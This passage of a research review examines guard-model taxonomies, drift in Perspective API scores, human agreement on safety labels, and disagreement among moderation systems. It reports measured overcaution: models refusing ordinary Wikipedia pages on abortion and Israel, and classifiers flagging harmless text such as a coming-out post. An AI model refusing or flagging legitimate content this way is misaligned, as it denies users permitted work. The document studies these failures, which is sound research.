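| Hate | O1, with violence | S9 | S10 |
| Self-harm | O6 | S10 | S11 |
| Sexual content | O2 | S11 | S12 |
| Guns | O4 | Part of S2, non-violent crimes | Part of S2, non-violent crimes |
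| Child exploitation | No separate category | S4 | S4 |
| Privacy | None | S6 | S7 |
| Intellectual property | None | S7 | S8 |
| Defamation | None | None | S5 |
| Elections | None | None | S13 |
| Attacks on code interpreters | None | None | S14 |

The riskiest change came in Llama Guard 3, when Meta inserted defamation at S5 and the old categories S5 to S11 each shifted to the next number. S10 changed from self-harm to hate. An application that showed a crisis line's number whenever it received S10 would, after the upgrade, have shown it to people flagged for hate and not to people flagged for self-harm. The software would have kept running, because S10 was still a valid code. Adding defamation at the end of the list would have avoided the problem. The move from version 1 to version 2 was easier to notice, because the codes changed from O to S and old rules would have stopped matching anything.

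The boundaries of some categories also changed. Under version 1, any reply to someone who said they wanted to harm themselves was a violation if it didn't point to health resources. Inan and colleagues specify that this applied "even if entirely supportive". From version 2 onwards, the self-harm category covers content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm. A kind reply that doesn't mention a helpline is therefore unsafe under the first policy and safe under the later ones.

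Meta's prompt for version 1 also prohibited encouraging people to use tobacco or alcohol, while later versions mention only drug crimes. Version 2 added a privacy category, which covers publishing a private person's medical records. Version 1's prompt also listed what each category allowed, such as discussing the arguments for and against owning guns, but Meta later dropped these lists.

Meta had good reasons to change the list. If it had kept the 2023 taxonomy, it would have had no category for false voting information or attacks on code interpreters. It also wanted to align its categories with those of MLCommons, an industry consortium, because guard models built on different policies are hard to compare.

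Version 4 kept version 3's codes and the category definitions used in the prompt, including a typing error in the definition of indiscriminate weapons. Meta calls it a "drop-in replacement" for two of the version 3 models. Rules that depend on the codes should keep working after this upgrade. The verdicts could still change, because version 4 is a different model and may apply the same definitions differently.

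### Perspective API's changing scores

A score's meaning can also change while its name, range and threshold stay the same. Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. The scores run from 0 to 1, and researchers have often counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a version, so the same sentence could get different scores in different years.

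Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text openings used to test whether language models continue a text in a toxic way. When they rescored the openings in February 2023, the average score was 0.19, down from 0.29 in the scores published in 2020. With the threshold still at 0.5, the number of openings classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%).

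A fixed threshold can turn a modest shift in scores into a large change in verdicts. For example, an opening whose score drops from 0.55 to 0.45 goes from toxic to non-toxic. Lowering the threshold would not have fully restored the old labels, because not all scores fell. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, but 232 went the other way. Perspective's other scores also shifted by different amounts, with "threat" changing about four times as much as "flirtation".

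The retraining also distorted comparisons between AI models. HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models, kept the toxicity results from when each model was added, so its ranking combined scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, although its outputs had not changed.

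Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. The main toxicity measure for a method called UDDIA dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% under the newer scores, within months of the method's publication. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. Papers often compare a new method with results copied from earlier papers, which gives the new method an unfair advantage when scores are drifting downwards.

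None of this shows that the newer scores were worse. Slurs and coded language change, so a toxicity model needs retraining. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) accept the need for retraining but criticise Jigsaw for doing it without version numbers or a change log. They also found that researchers chose thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and often didn't report them. Without knowing the threshold and the model version, a reader can't tell whether two results differ because of them or because of the texts.

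Pozzobon and colleagues recommended using the same version of Perspective to rescore all the texts in a comparison, but Jigsaw is closing Perspective on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score a new model's outputs on the scale that earlier studies used, or check an old score by running the text again.

Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but it doesn't help with other texts and can't recreate the scores of earlier versions of Perspective.

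Hartmann and colleagues warn that switching to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an obvious free replacement, would create the same dependence, since OpenAI can change its model too. For now, they recommend downloadable models with clear version numbers. Researchers using guard models that take their policy from a prompt would also need to record the version of the prompt.

### Tracking the same texts over time

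Pozzobon and colleagues also advised benchmark maintainers to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it regularly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues used a similar method to monitor OpenAI and DeepSeek in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They chose 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center and 20 from research on censorship in China. They then collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and fixed each page at one revision.

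About every two weeks in the summer of 2025, the team asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each page. The team added GPT-5 after its release in August. DeepSeek received the pages in English and Chinese. The team also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week. Because the pages stayed the same, users sending worse messages could not explain a change in the results.

| System | What the study counted | Overall rate | Rate on topics sensitive in China | Pages with inconsistent results |
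|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Refusals | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | Refusals | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Flags | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | Refusals | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | Refusals | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

Dai and colleagues use "flagged" for both refusals and flags, which mixes actions with findings. The reasons for the refusals and flags also differed. DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China, such as freedom of speech. OpenAI's endpoint also flagged these topics most often, but mostly for violence, which accounted for 81.5% of all its flags. It flagged a page about Joe Biden's family that described the car crash in which his first wife and daughter died. If DeepSeek refuses a page about political persecution and OpenAI's endpoint flags it, DeepSeek may be responding to the politics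 and the endpoint to the violence.

The fall in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is also hard to interpret. Of GPT-4.1's refusals, 69.8% cited page length as a reason, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals, both models refused about 1.2% of pages. Length may not have been the real reason, though, because GPT-4.1 refused a long page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but it repeated longer pages on other subjects.

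The last column of the table shows how many pages each system sometimes accepted and sometimes refused or flagged. The endpoint's count of 92 is puzzling because Dai and colleagues also describe the endpoint as constant between public updates. They included results from an older version, which may explain the count.

The study found two notable changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. In mid-August, the team had begun shortening and retrying pages that a model refused as too long, but that would have lowered the refusal rates, so it can't explain the increases.

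These percentages come from very few pages. GPT-5's increase on abortion was due to two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The models' answers also vary by chance, and the team normally requested each page only once per round. To check whether a change was real, they sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. GPT-4.1 had only recently started refusing the page "Abortion". In this test it explicitly refused that page 88 times, and it never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. If it had refused "Abortion" 88% of the time all along, the chance of it accepting the page even twice in a row would have been only about 1.4%, so its behaviour probably did change.

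In the same check, GPT-4.1 refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 attempts, although the regular monitoring had never recorded a refusal for it. A single request can therefore be unreliable, which makes the increase for Israel less certain because it is based on single requests for a small number of pages.

The causes are unknown. GPT-5's refusals rose in the same week that the Texas legislature passed a bill on abortion medication, and GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages about Israel while the war in Gaza was in the news. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have changed its policies in response, but acknowledge that this is speculation. A routine model update could have had the same effect.

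## Do human reviewers agree when they use the same labels?

Human reviewers agree well on some safety labels and poorly on others. In studies from 2026, agreement corrected for chance ranges from about zero on whether one slur is reclaimed to a perfect 1.00 on whether replies to one type of jailbreak attack were safe. This matters because developers train guard models on labels that people assigned and use similar labels to score them. Agreement depends heavily on whether reviewers apply one detailed rule or give their own opinions.

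### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling. In prescriptive labelling, reviewers apply one written rule whether or not they agree with it, as a company's moderators do. In descriptive labelling, each reviewer gives a personal view, as in a survey. If reviewers disagree in prescriptive labelling, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the dataset's makers should fix the problem. In descriptive labelling, the disagreement may be a real difference of opinion, which the dataset is meant to record.

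To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
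| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help people agree. Those who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal views, so they were probably falling back on their own opinions. Many harm categories for guard models are also defined in only a sentence or so, and reviewers who use the same one may be applying different rules.

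### Published agreement figures

The agreement figures for the best-known guard-model datasets are no longer recent, as they date from 2023 to early 2025. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired crowdworkers to judge a chatbot's answers to provocative questions. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's first dataset of labelled conversations. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports how well people agreed on the three questions that the WildGuard model answers.

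Three studies from 2026 gave reviewers a written policy or criterion. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, trained native speakers applied Twitter's hate policy to tweets from a single day. Reviewers in *CourtGuard* applied the MLCommons safety policy to replies from AI models, and those in *JailMeter* judged the results of jailbreak attacks against a defined criterion.

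| Study | Raters | Items | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Over 70, about 3 per item | 99,734 questions with answers | Safe or unsafe, after checking 14 harm categories | 82% (raw) |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | 12, at least 3 per item | 26,541 prompts and conversations | Safe, needs caution, or a harm category | About 74% (raw) |
| Rao and colleagues, 2024 | 3 per item | 1,725 requests with replies | Harmful request? Refusal? Harmful reply? | Fleiss' kappa 0.55, 0.72 and 0.50 |
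| Tonneau and colleagues, 2026 | 36, with 3 per item | 540,000 tweets | Hateful, offensive or neutral | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| *CourtGuard*, 2026 | 3 | 850 replies | Safe or unsafe | Fleiss' kappa 0.79 on average (0.48 to 1.00 by dataset) |
| *JailMeter*, 2026 | 3 | 100 attacks | Result under the defined criterion | Fleiss' kappa 0.86 |

The raw percentages are hard to compare with the kappas. If the 82% for BeaverTails counts matching pairs of raters, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, because 55% of the labels were "unsafe" and chance would produce about 51% agreement. The 74% for NVIDIA's dataset would be weak if raters chose only between safe and unsafe, but much better if they chose among more than a dozen categories. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's follow-up, reports the same 74% and the same total of 86,736 annotations, so it doesn't add a second measurement.

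Rare labels lower kappa here too, even when reviewers mostly agree. In *CourtGuard*, all the reviewers agreed on 92% of the replies to a type of jailbreak called DAN and 93% of the replies to another called PAIR, but kappa was 0.53 for DAN and 0.89 for PAIR. The figures imply that the rarer label made up only about 6% of the labels for DAN but about a third for PAIR. When Tonneau and colleagues' reviewers looked for scams, which are rare, raw agreement was above 97%, but kappa averaged 0.25 across the eight languages.

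Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked. They seem to agree more easily on what a model did than on what someone meant or how much harm could follow. WildGuard's reviewers agreed more about whether a model had refused than about whether a request or reply was harmful. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.74 to 0.82 for explicit refusals, 0.49 to 0.61 for whether a cautious, partial answer gave real help, and only 0.08 to 0.25 for breaking down the intent behind a request.

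Reviewers also find it hard to agree on how harmful an answer is. BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed 61% of the time when ranking answers by harmlessness, and guessing would have produced agreement on about half of simple two-way comparisons. Some of their agreement came from a rule that required them to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one.

A written policy doesn't guarantee high agreement. Tonneau and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.50, well below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues achieved with detailed guidelines, although both teams used prescriptive labelling. Twitter's policy may have been less clear, but other differences could also explain the gap. Tonneau and colleagues used three labels instead of two, and only about 0.3% of ordinary tweets were hateful. Their kappa also varied by language, from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

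*JailMeter* treats its reviewers' high agreement (a kappa of 0.86) as confirmation that its criterion is objective. That agreement shows that three people could apply the criterion consistently to 100 cases, but they could have applied a badly chosen criterion just as consistently.

### Labelling what an agent did wrong

An agent's actions are harder to label than a single message, because a reviewer has to follow a chain of events and decide which step mattered. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic records of agents carrying out tasks, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe record has one label for the source of the risk, one for the failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and one for the resulting harm.

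Three graduate students with research backgrounds in agent safety independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records, using the full definitions and rules. The table compares their labels with the benchmark's final labels.

| Label | Number of options | Students' average match | Range across students | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 84.7% | 82% to 86% | 46.8% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 67.3% | 60% to 72% | 16.5% |
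| Harm | 10 | 84.7% | 80% to 88% | 40.6% |

These percentages measure how often the students matched the benchmark, not how often they matched each other. The models' figures cover all the unsafe records, so the comparison with the students is approximate.

Li and colleagues attribute reviewers' lower agreement on failure mode to categories with similar meanings. Allowing only one label per record probably lowers agreement further. For example, an agent that installs a malicious tool without asking its user has both chosen a malicious tool and acted without confirmation. Under the rules, reviewers must pick the failure most central to what went wrong, and two reviewers could reasonably choose differently.

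Before this test, five members of the research team had checked all 1,000 records. They changed the safe or unsafe label on only five records but made 165 corrections to the detailed labels, affecting 129 unsafe records. The safe and unsafe labels therefore look much more stable than the detailed ones. They may be less stable than they look, because the team was checking existing labels instead of starting from scratch, and people tend to accept an answer they are shown.

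The best model scored 16.5% on failure mode, so far below the students' 67% that unclear categories can't explain most of the gap. But a future model that scored well above 70% might only have learned how the benchmark makers decide ambiguous cases.

### Reclaimed slurs

A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it with pride or affection. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied 100 social media posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (used against gay people) and the b-word (used against women). They recruited 21 raters from the affected communities through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and six to nine people rated the posts for each slur. The raters received definitions but no training, so the task was closer to descriptive labelling.

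Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Fleiss' kappa but can handle missing answers. Alpha never rose above 0.33, and its highest values were for the question of whether the slur was derogatory.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One rater took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Raters also couldn't see who had written a post, so Chance and colleagues asked them whether a moderation model should report it as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author didn't. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 when the author was assumed to be a member and between −0.06 and 0.25 when the author was assumed to be an outsider, so uncertainty about the author's identity can't fully explain the disagreement.

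Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same posts to audit four guard models and moderation services, four general-purpose models and Perspective API. They treated the raters' majority vote on whether a slur was reclaimed as the right answer. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa between each system and the majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, kappa was below zero for nearly every system. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities.

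The human ratings make this conclusion less certain. When Chance and colleagues combined their two types of reclamation into one label, as the audit later did, agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Raters agreed no better than chance on the n-word, so their majority vote is a poor test of any system there, and the systems' poor results could come partly from unreliable labels. Chance and Chang acknowledge that people also find the task hard, but they interpret the differences between slurs mainly as a failure of the systems.

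The raters and the systems also had different tasks. The raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the audit's basic prompt for the models didn't include that assumption. Llama Guard 3 only classified the text as safe or unsafe, and Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" as "derogatory".

Whichever labels are right, WildGuard did not separate reclaimed uses from other uses, since it flagged every post that the majority considered reclaimed and nearly all the others. However, its developers designed it for conversations with chatbots, and these were social media posts.

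### Mistakes or real differences?

Researchers can treat disagreement between reviewers as mistakes to remove, and some of it clearly does come from mistakes. Tonneau and colleagues hid four posts with known answers in each batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch if a reviewer missed any of them. This approach suits a platform that has to apply one policy to everyone.

The other possible explanation is that people apply different standards even when they use the same label. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this. They assigned raters to groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally careless. Yet pairs of raters disagreed 26% of the time when they gave their personal views and only 6% of the time when they followed detailed guidelines. Carelessness therefore probably explains only a small part of the 26%, unless the guidelines also made people concentrate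 harder.

A better test needs many ratings of the same item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, and kept every individual rating from the other 104. Just over 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

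Safety experts at the company also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of conversations the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out in a vote of 104 people, so the imbalance suggests the experts had a stricter standard. It doesn't show which standard was better, because the experts may have recognised harms the crowd missed or objected to things most people accept.

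Agreement also differed between racial and ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed with each other most by one statistic, and white raters did by two others. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from errors and badly designed questions. Asking the same people to rate the same conversations again a few weeks later would help, because they should be more likely to repeat a rating they believe in than a mistake.

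The cause of the disagreement is also uncertain in the slur study. Chance and colleagues argue that the disagreement is meaningful, and their interviews with seven of the raters suggest that personal history shaped the answers. But raters also found some questions confusing and struggled to tell the two types of reclamation apart, so clearer questions might have removed some of the disagreement without changing anyone's views.

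### Benchmarks with one right answer

Most benchmarks reduce several people's answers to one label, usually by majority vote, which hides how close the vote was. Suppose 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe. If a benchmark's makers chose three people at random, the majority would say "unsafe" about 35% of the time. A guard model's verdict on that conversation could therefore be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

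Researchers also have to decide what to do with unclear cases, and their choices change what "unsafe" means:

- **Ties.** *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) reuses the prompts from Aegis 2.0 and counts a tied vote as "unsafe".
- **Ambiguous labels.** About 13% of the labels in NVIDIA's first dataset were "needs caution". NVIDIA trained one guard model to treat these cases as unsafe and another to treat them as safe.
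- **Items without a majority.** Rao and colleagues removed these from WildGuard's test set, which probably made the test easier than real traffic.
- **Labels from models.** NVIDIA's reviewers judged whole conversations, so an "unsafe" label could refer to a harmful request that the chatbot had refused. For Aegis 2.0, three language models decided whether the replies in those conversations were harmful.

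The smaller release of BeaverTails has 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, each judged by only one crowdworker, so readers can't tell which labels other reviewers might have disagreed with.

Rao and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on their test set and rechecked the items where it disagreed with the human label. This can catch human mistakes, except those that GPT-4 also makes. The recheck may also have given GPT-4 a small advantage when they later compared it with other systems on the same test set.

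A majority label is still reasonable when a benchmark tests one written policy that reviewers can apply consistently. In that case, the benchmark's makers should publish the reviewers' instructions along with the agreement figures, and report scores separately for unanimous and disputed items. A guard model that is wrong on unanimous items has a clearer problem than one that disagrees with a two-to-one majority, and a lead of a point or two that comes only from disputed items may mean little.

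For descriptive labels, researchers can compare a system's score with the share of people who hold a view. Chance and colleagues did this for Perspective API, treating its score for attacks on identity as a probability. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between that score and the share of raters who wanted the post reported was 0.14 when raters supposed the author was an outsider and 0.42 when they supposed the author was Black. Perspective's scores were much closer to how these raters would treat an outsider's post. A single "hateful" or "not hateful" label per post would have hidden this difference.

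## How often do independent systems give different verdicts on the same input?

Independent guardrails often give different verdicts on the same input, but few studies measure how often. Most compare each system with a set of right answers, not with other systems, though the resulting error rates still set a minimum for disagreement. The error rates in Safety-Flag, a benchmark from July 2026, imply that two models gave different verdicts on at least 61% of the items. One of the few direct comparisons found that three advertising services disagreed on 42% of the news articles they had all rated.

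### One question for seven benchmarks

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined about 1,400 items from seven existing safety benchmarks and reduced each benchmark's labels to "flag" or "do not flag". Every benchmark contributed 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, so a system couldn't score well by flagging everything.

| Benchmark | What the system judges | What counts as "flag" |
|---|---|---|
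| BeaverTails | A question with its answer | Any of 14 harm categories |
| XSTest | A request | A truly unsafe request, not one that only sounds unsafe |
| Ethics | A described action | An immoral action |
| WildGuard | A request, sometimes disguised | A harmful request |
| Aegis | A request or conversation | An unsafe one |
| ToxiChat | A query or dialogue | Toxic content |
| ToxiGen | A statement about a group | A toxicity score of 4 or 5 out of 5 from human raters |

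The word "flag" therefore means something different in each row. In the Ethics row, a confession to reading a friend's diary could count as "flag", although few moderators would remove it. Hu acknowledges that the benchmarks use different notions of unsafe content, and reports results for each separately.

To check the mapping, Hu had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items without seeing the existing labels. Their kappas with the mapped labels were 0.89 and 0.87. Agreement was weakest for Aegis, at 0.68 and 0.61, which is roughly four or five mismatches in 25 items. The two models had a kappa of 0.91 with each other on those items, so they were probably applying a different standard from the one used for Aegis's labels.

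This check involved no people and left out ToxiGen. For ToxiGen, Hu dropped every statement with a mid-range toxicity score of 3, which removed the cases the systems were most likely to disagree on.

### Opposite errors on the same items

Hu tested six general-purpose open models, four dedicated guard models and three further models for reference. The table shows a selection. The guard models' figures leave out Ethics because these models aren't designed to judge whether an action is moral.

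| System | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (reference) | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Aegis (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% |

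Llama 3.1 flagged 84.8% of the harmless items and OLMo 2 flagged 9.8%. Even if Llama flagged everything that OLMo did, the two models gave different verdicts on at least 75% of these items. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 46% for the harmful items and about 61% for the whole benchmark. For example, Llama flagged a sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents, while OLMo passed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

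These two are small models, now about two years old, and part of the gap comes from how Hu asked the question. The general models had to answer (A) for "flag" or (B) for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false alarms on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instructions instead cut them to 49%. On Ethics, OLMo missed 80% of immoral actions before the swap and 2% after it, but its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Hu notes that Llama still erred towards flagging under every version of the prompt. But the 85% figure comes from one particular prompt, and another prompt could have made the two models look much more alike.

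All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, which flagged 32.9% of the harmless items. Their misses varied much more than their false alarms. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, and Hu attributes many of these misses to the guard's narrow four-category policy. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names.

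Coverage matters even more when the test material comes from specialised fields. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on over 100,000 safe and unsafe examples, which they had used language models to generate from more than 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, law and social media. WildGuard caught 85.1% of the unsafe social media messages, Amazon's Bedrock 27.9% and Microsoft's Azure 12.7%. WildGuard and Azure must therefore have disagreed on at least 72% of these messages.

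In finance, Azure caught almost nothing, while Llama Guard 2 caught 82.8%. Azure's main harm categories don't include fraud, so its classifier can work as designed and still let a fraud scheme through. Versions of Llama Guard also differed widely. On examples based on the EU's AI Act, recall was 53.4% for Llama Guard 2 and 3.8% for Llama Guard 4.

### When the least certain cases go to people

A company could try to reduce errors by automating the clear cases and sending the rest to human reviewers. Hu estimated how well this would work by ranking each general model's verdicts by confidence, setting aside the least confident half, and counting the errors in the half that stayed automated. For comparison, setting aside a random half would leave the error rate unchanged.

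| Model | Error rate with no review | Error rate in the automated half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Setting aside the least certain verdicts for review lowered the error rate among the rest for every model, but it helped OLMo least because OLMo was confident in many of its wrong verdicts. With OLMo, reviewers would see half of all the content, and a quarter of the verdicts they didn't see would still be wrong. These figures don't account for reviewers' own mistakes, since no one reviewed the items. Reviewing half the content is also a heavy workload. When Hu set aside only the least certain fifth, the error rate fell to 7.3% for Qwen2.5 32B but was still 29.0% for OLMo.

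Confidence scores are hard to compare between models. On average, the general models were 94% confident and 74% correct. Hu corrected for this overconfidence by dividing each model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of "flag" against "do not flag") by a number fitted to that model, which was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama. After this correction, a raw confidence of 99% becomes about 85% for OLMo but only 62% for Llama. A company that sent every verdict below 90% raw confidence to a reviewer would therefore apply a different standard to each model. The correction brings confidence closer to accuracy, but it doesn't change any model's verdicts or the order in which its cases would go to review.

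### Five commercial services

Commercial moderation services disagree with each other, as small open models do. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services between March and August 2024, using four datasets of hateful and harmless text. The table shows two of the datasets. Civil Comments has 50,000 mostly long, explicit comments, and ToxiGen has 7,800 statements that are often hateful without using slurs.

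| Service | Civil Comments: false alarms | Civil Comments: misses | ToxiGen: false alarms | ToxiGen: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

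OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen may be a misprint. Hateful and harmless statements are equally common in the dataset, so the two error rates in the table would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%, which would fit a miss rate of about 54%.

Google Natural Language and Perspective both come from Google, yet their error rates imply that they gave different verdicts on at least 37% of the Civil Comments sample. The choice of dataset also affects which service looks best. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which its maker Jigsaw had published, but did much worse on the other three datasets.

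For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which all the human annotators agreed. The services therefore disagreed about texts that people found clear, and they might have disagreed more on ambiguous ones. The labels were imperfect, however. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the services' errors from ToxiGen and HateXplain, another of the datasets, and judged that, depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the false alarms were hateful and 7% to 12% of the misses were not.

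Some of the disagreement comes from thresholds. Perspective missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful statements. Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the services gave customers little guidance on setting thresholds.

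The results are also a snapshot. OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024, after the audit ended.

### Scores for the same hateful sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems scored identical sentences. The study built over 1.3 million sentences from templates, covering 125 groups, from Christians to college students. A typical sentence said that all or some members of a group were criminals, sometimes followed by a call to act against them. The study also included positive and neutral sentences about each group. The systems were the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Perspective API, and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large).

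Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. This gap is hard to interpret because the two endpoints return a confidence that the text is hateful, while the general-purpose models rated how extreme it was, from 1 to 10. The rough mapping between OpenAI's and Azure's ratings also mixed confidence with severity.

The positive sentences provide better evidence, since some systems scored them near the top of the scale and others near the bottom.

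| Sentences | A high average score | A low average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about "woke people" | 0.943 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.417 (OpenAI's endpoint) |
| Hateful, about Christians | 0.970 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.588 (GPT-4o) |
| Positive, about alt-right members | 0.957 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.000 (GPT-4o) |
| Positive, about white nationalists | Over 0.99 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.02 (OpenAI's endpoint) |

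Mistral's endpoint seems to treat the mention of some groups as a sign of hate speech, whatever the sentence says about them. The systems also disagree about praise that contains a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people." For slurs against Black people, average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 for Claude and from 0.018 to 0.142 for OpenAI's endpoint. Either verdict is defensible, because these sentences praise a group while using an abusive word for it.

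Two systems could give a sentence the same score and still reach different verdicts because their thresholds differ. Fasching and Lelkes inferred hate-speech cut-offs of about 0.40 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.629 for Mistral's. If both scored a sentence at 0.5, only OpenAI's endpoint would flag it.

Prompt wording doesn't seem to explain the differences between the general-purpose models. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model's answers stayed highly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9. They also report substantial disagreement between the models in this test, but give no figure for it. By contrast, swapping the answer letters caused large swings in Safety-Flag, although Hu's models were smaller and swapping letters is a different kind of change from rewording a prompt.

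The sentences are artificial, and most of the hateful ones are blunt, so real posts could produce more or less disagreement. The study also can't show which system is closest to human opinion. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' results with human perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work.

### What two classes create and conceal

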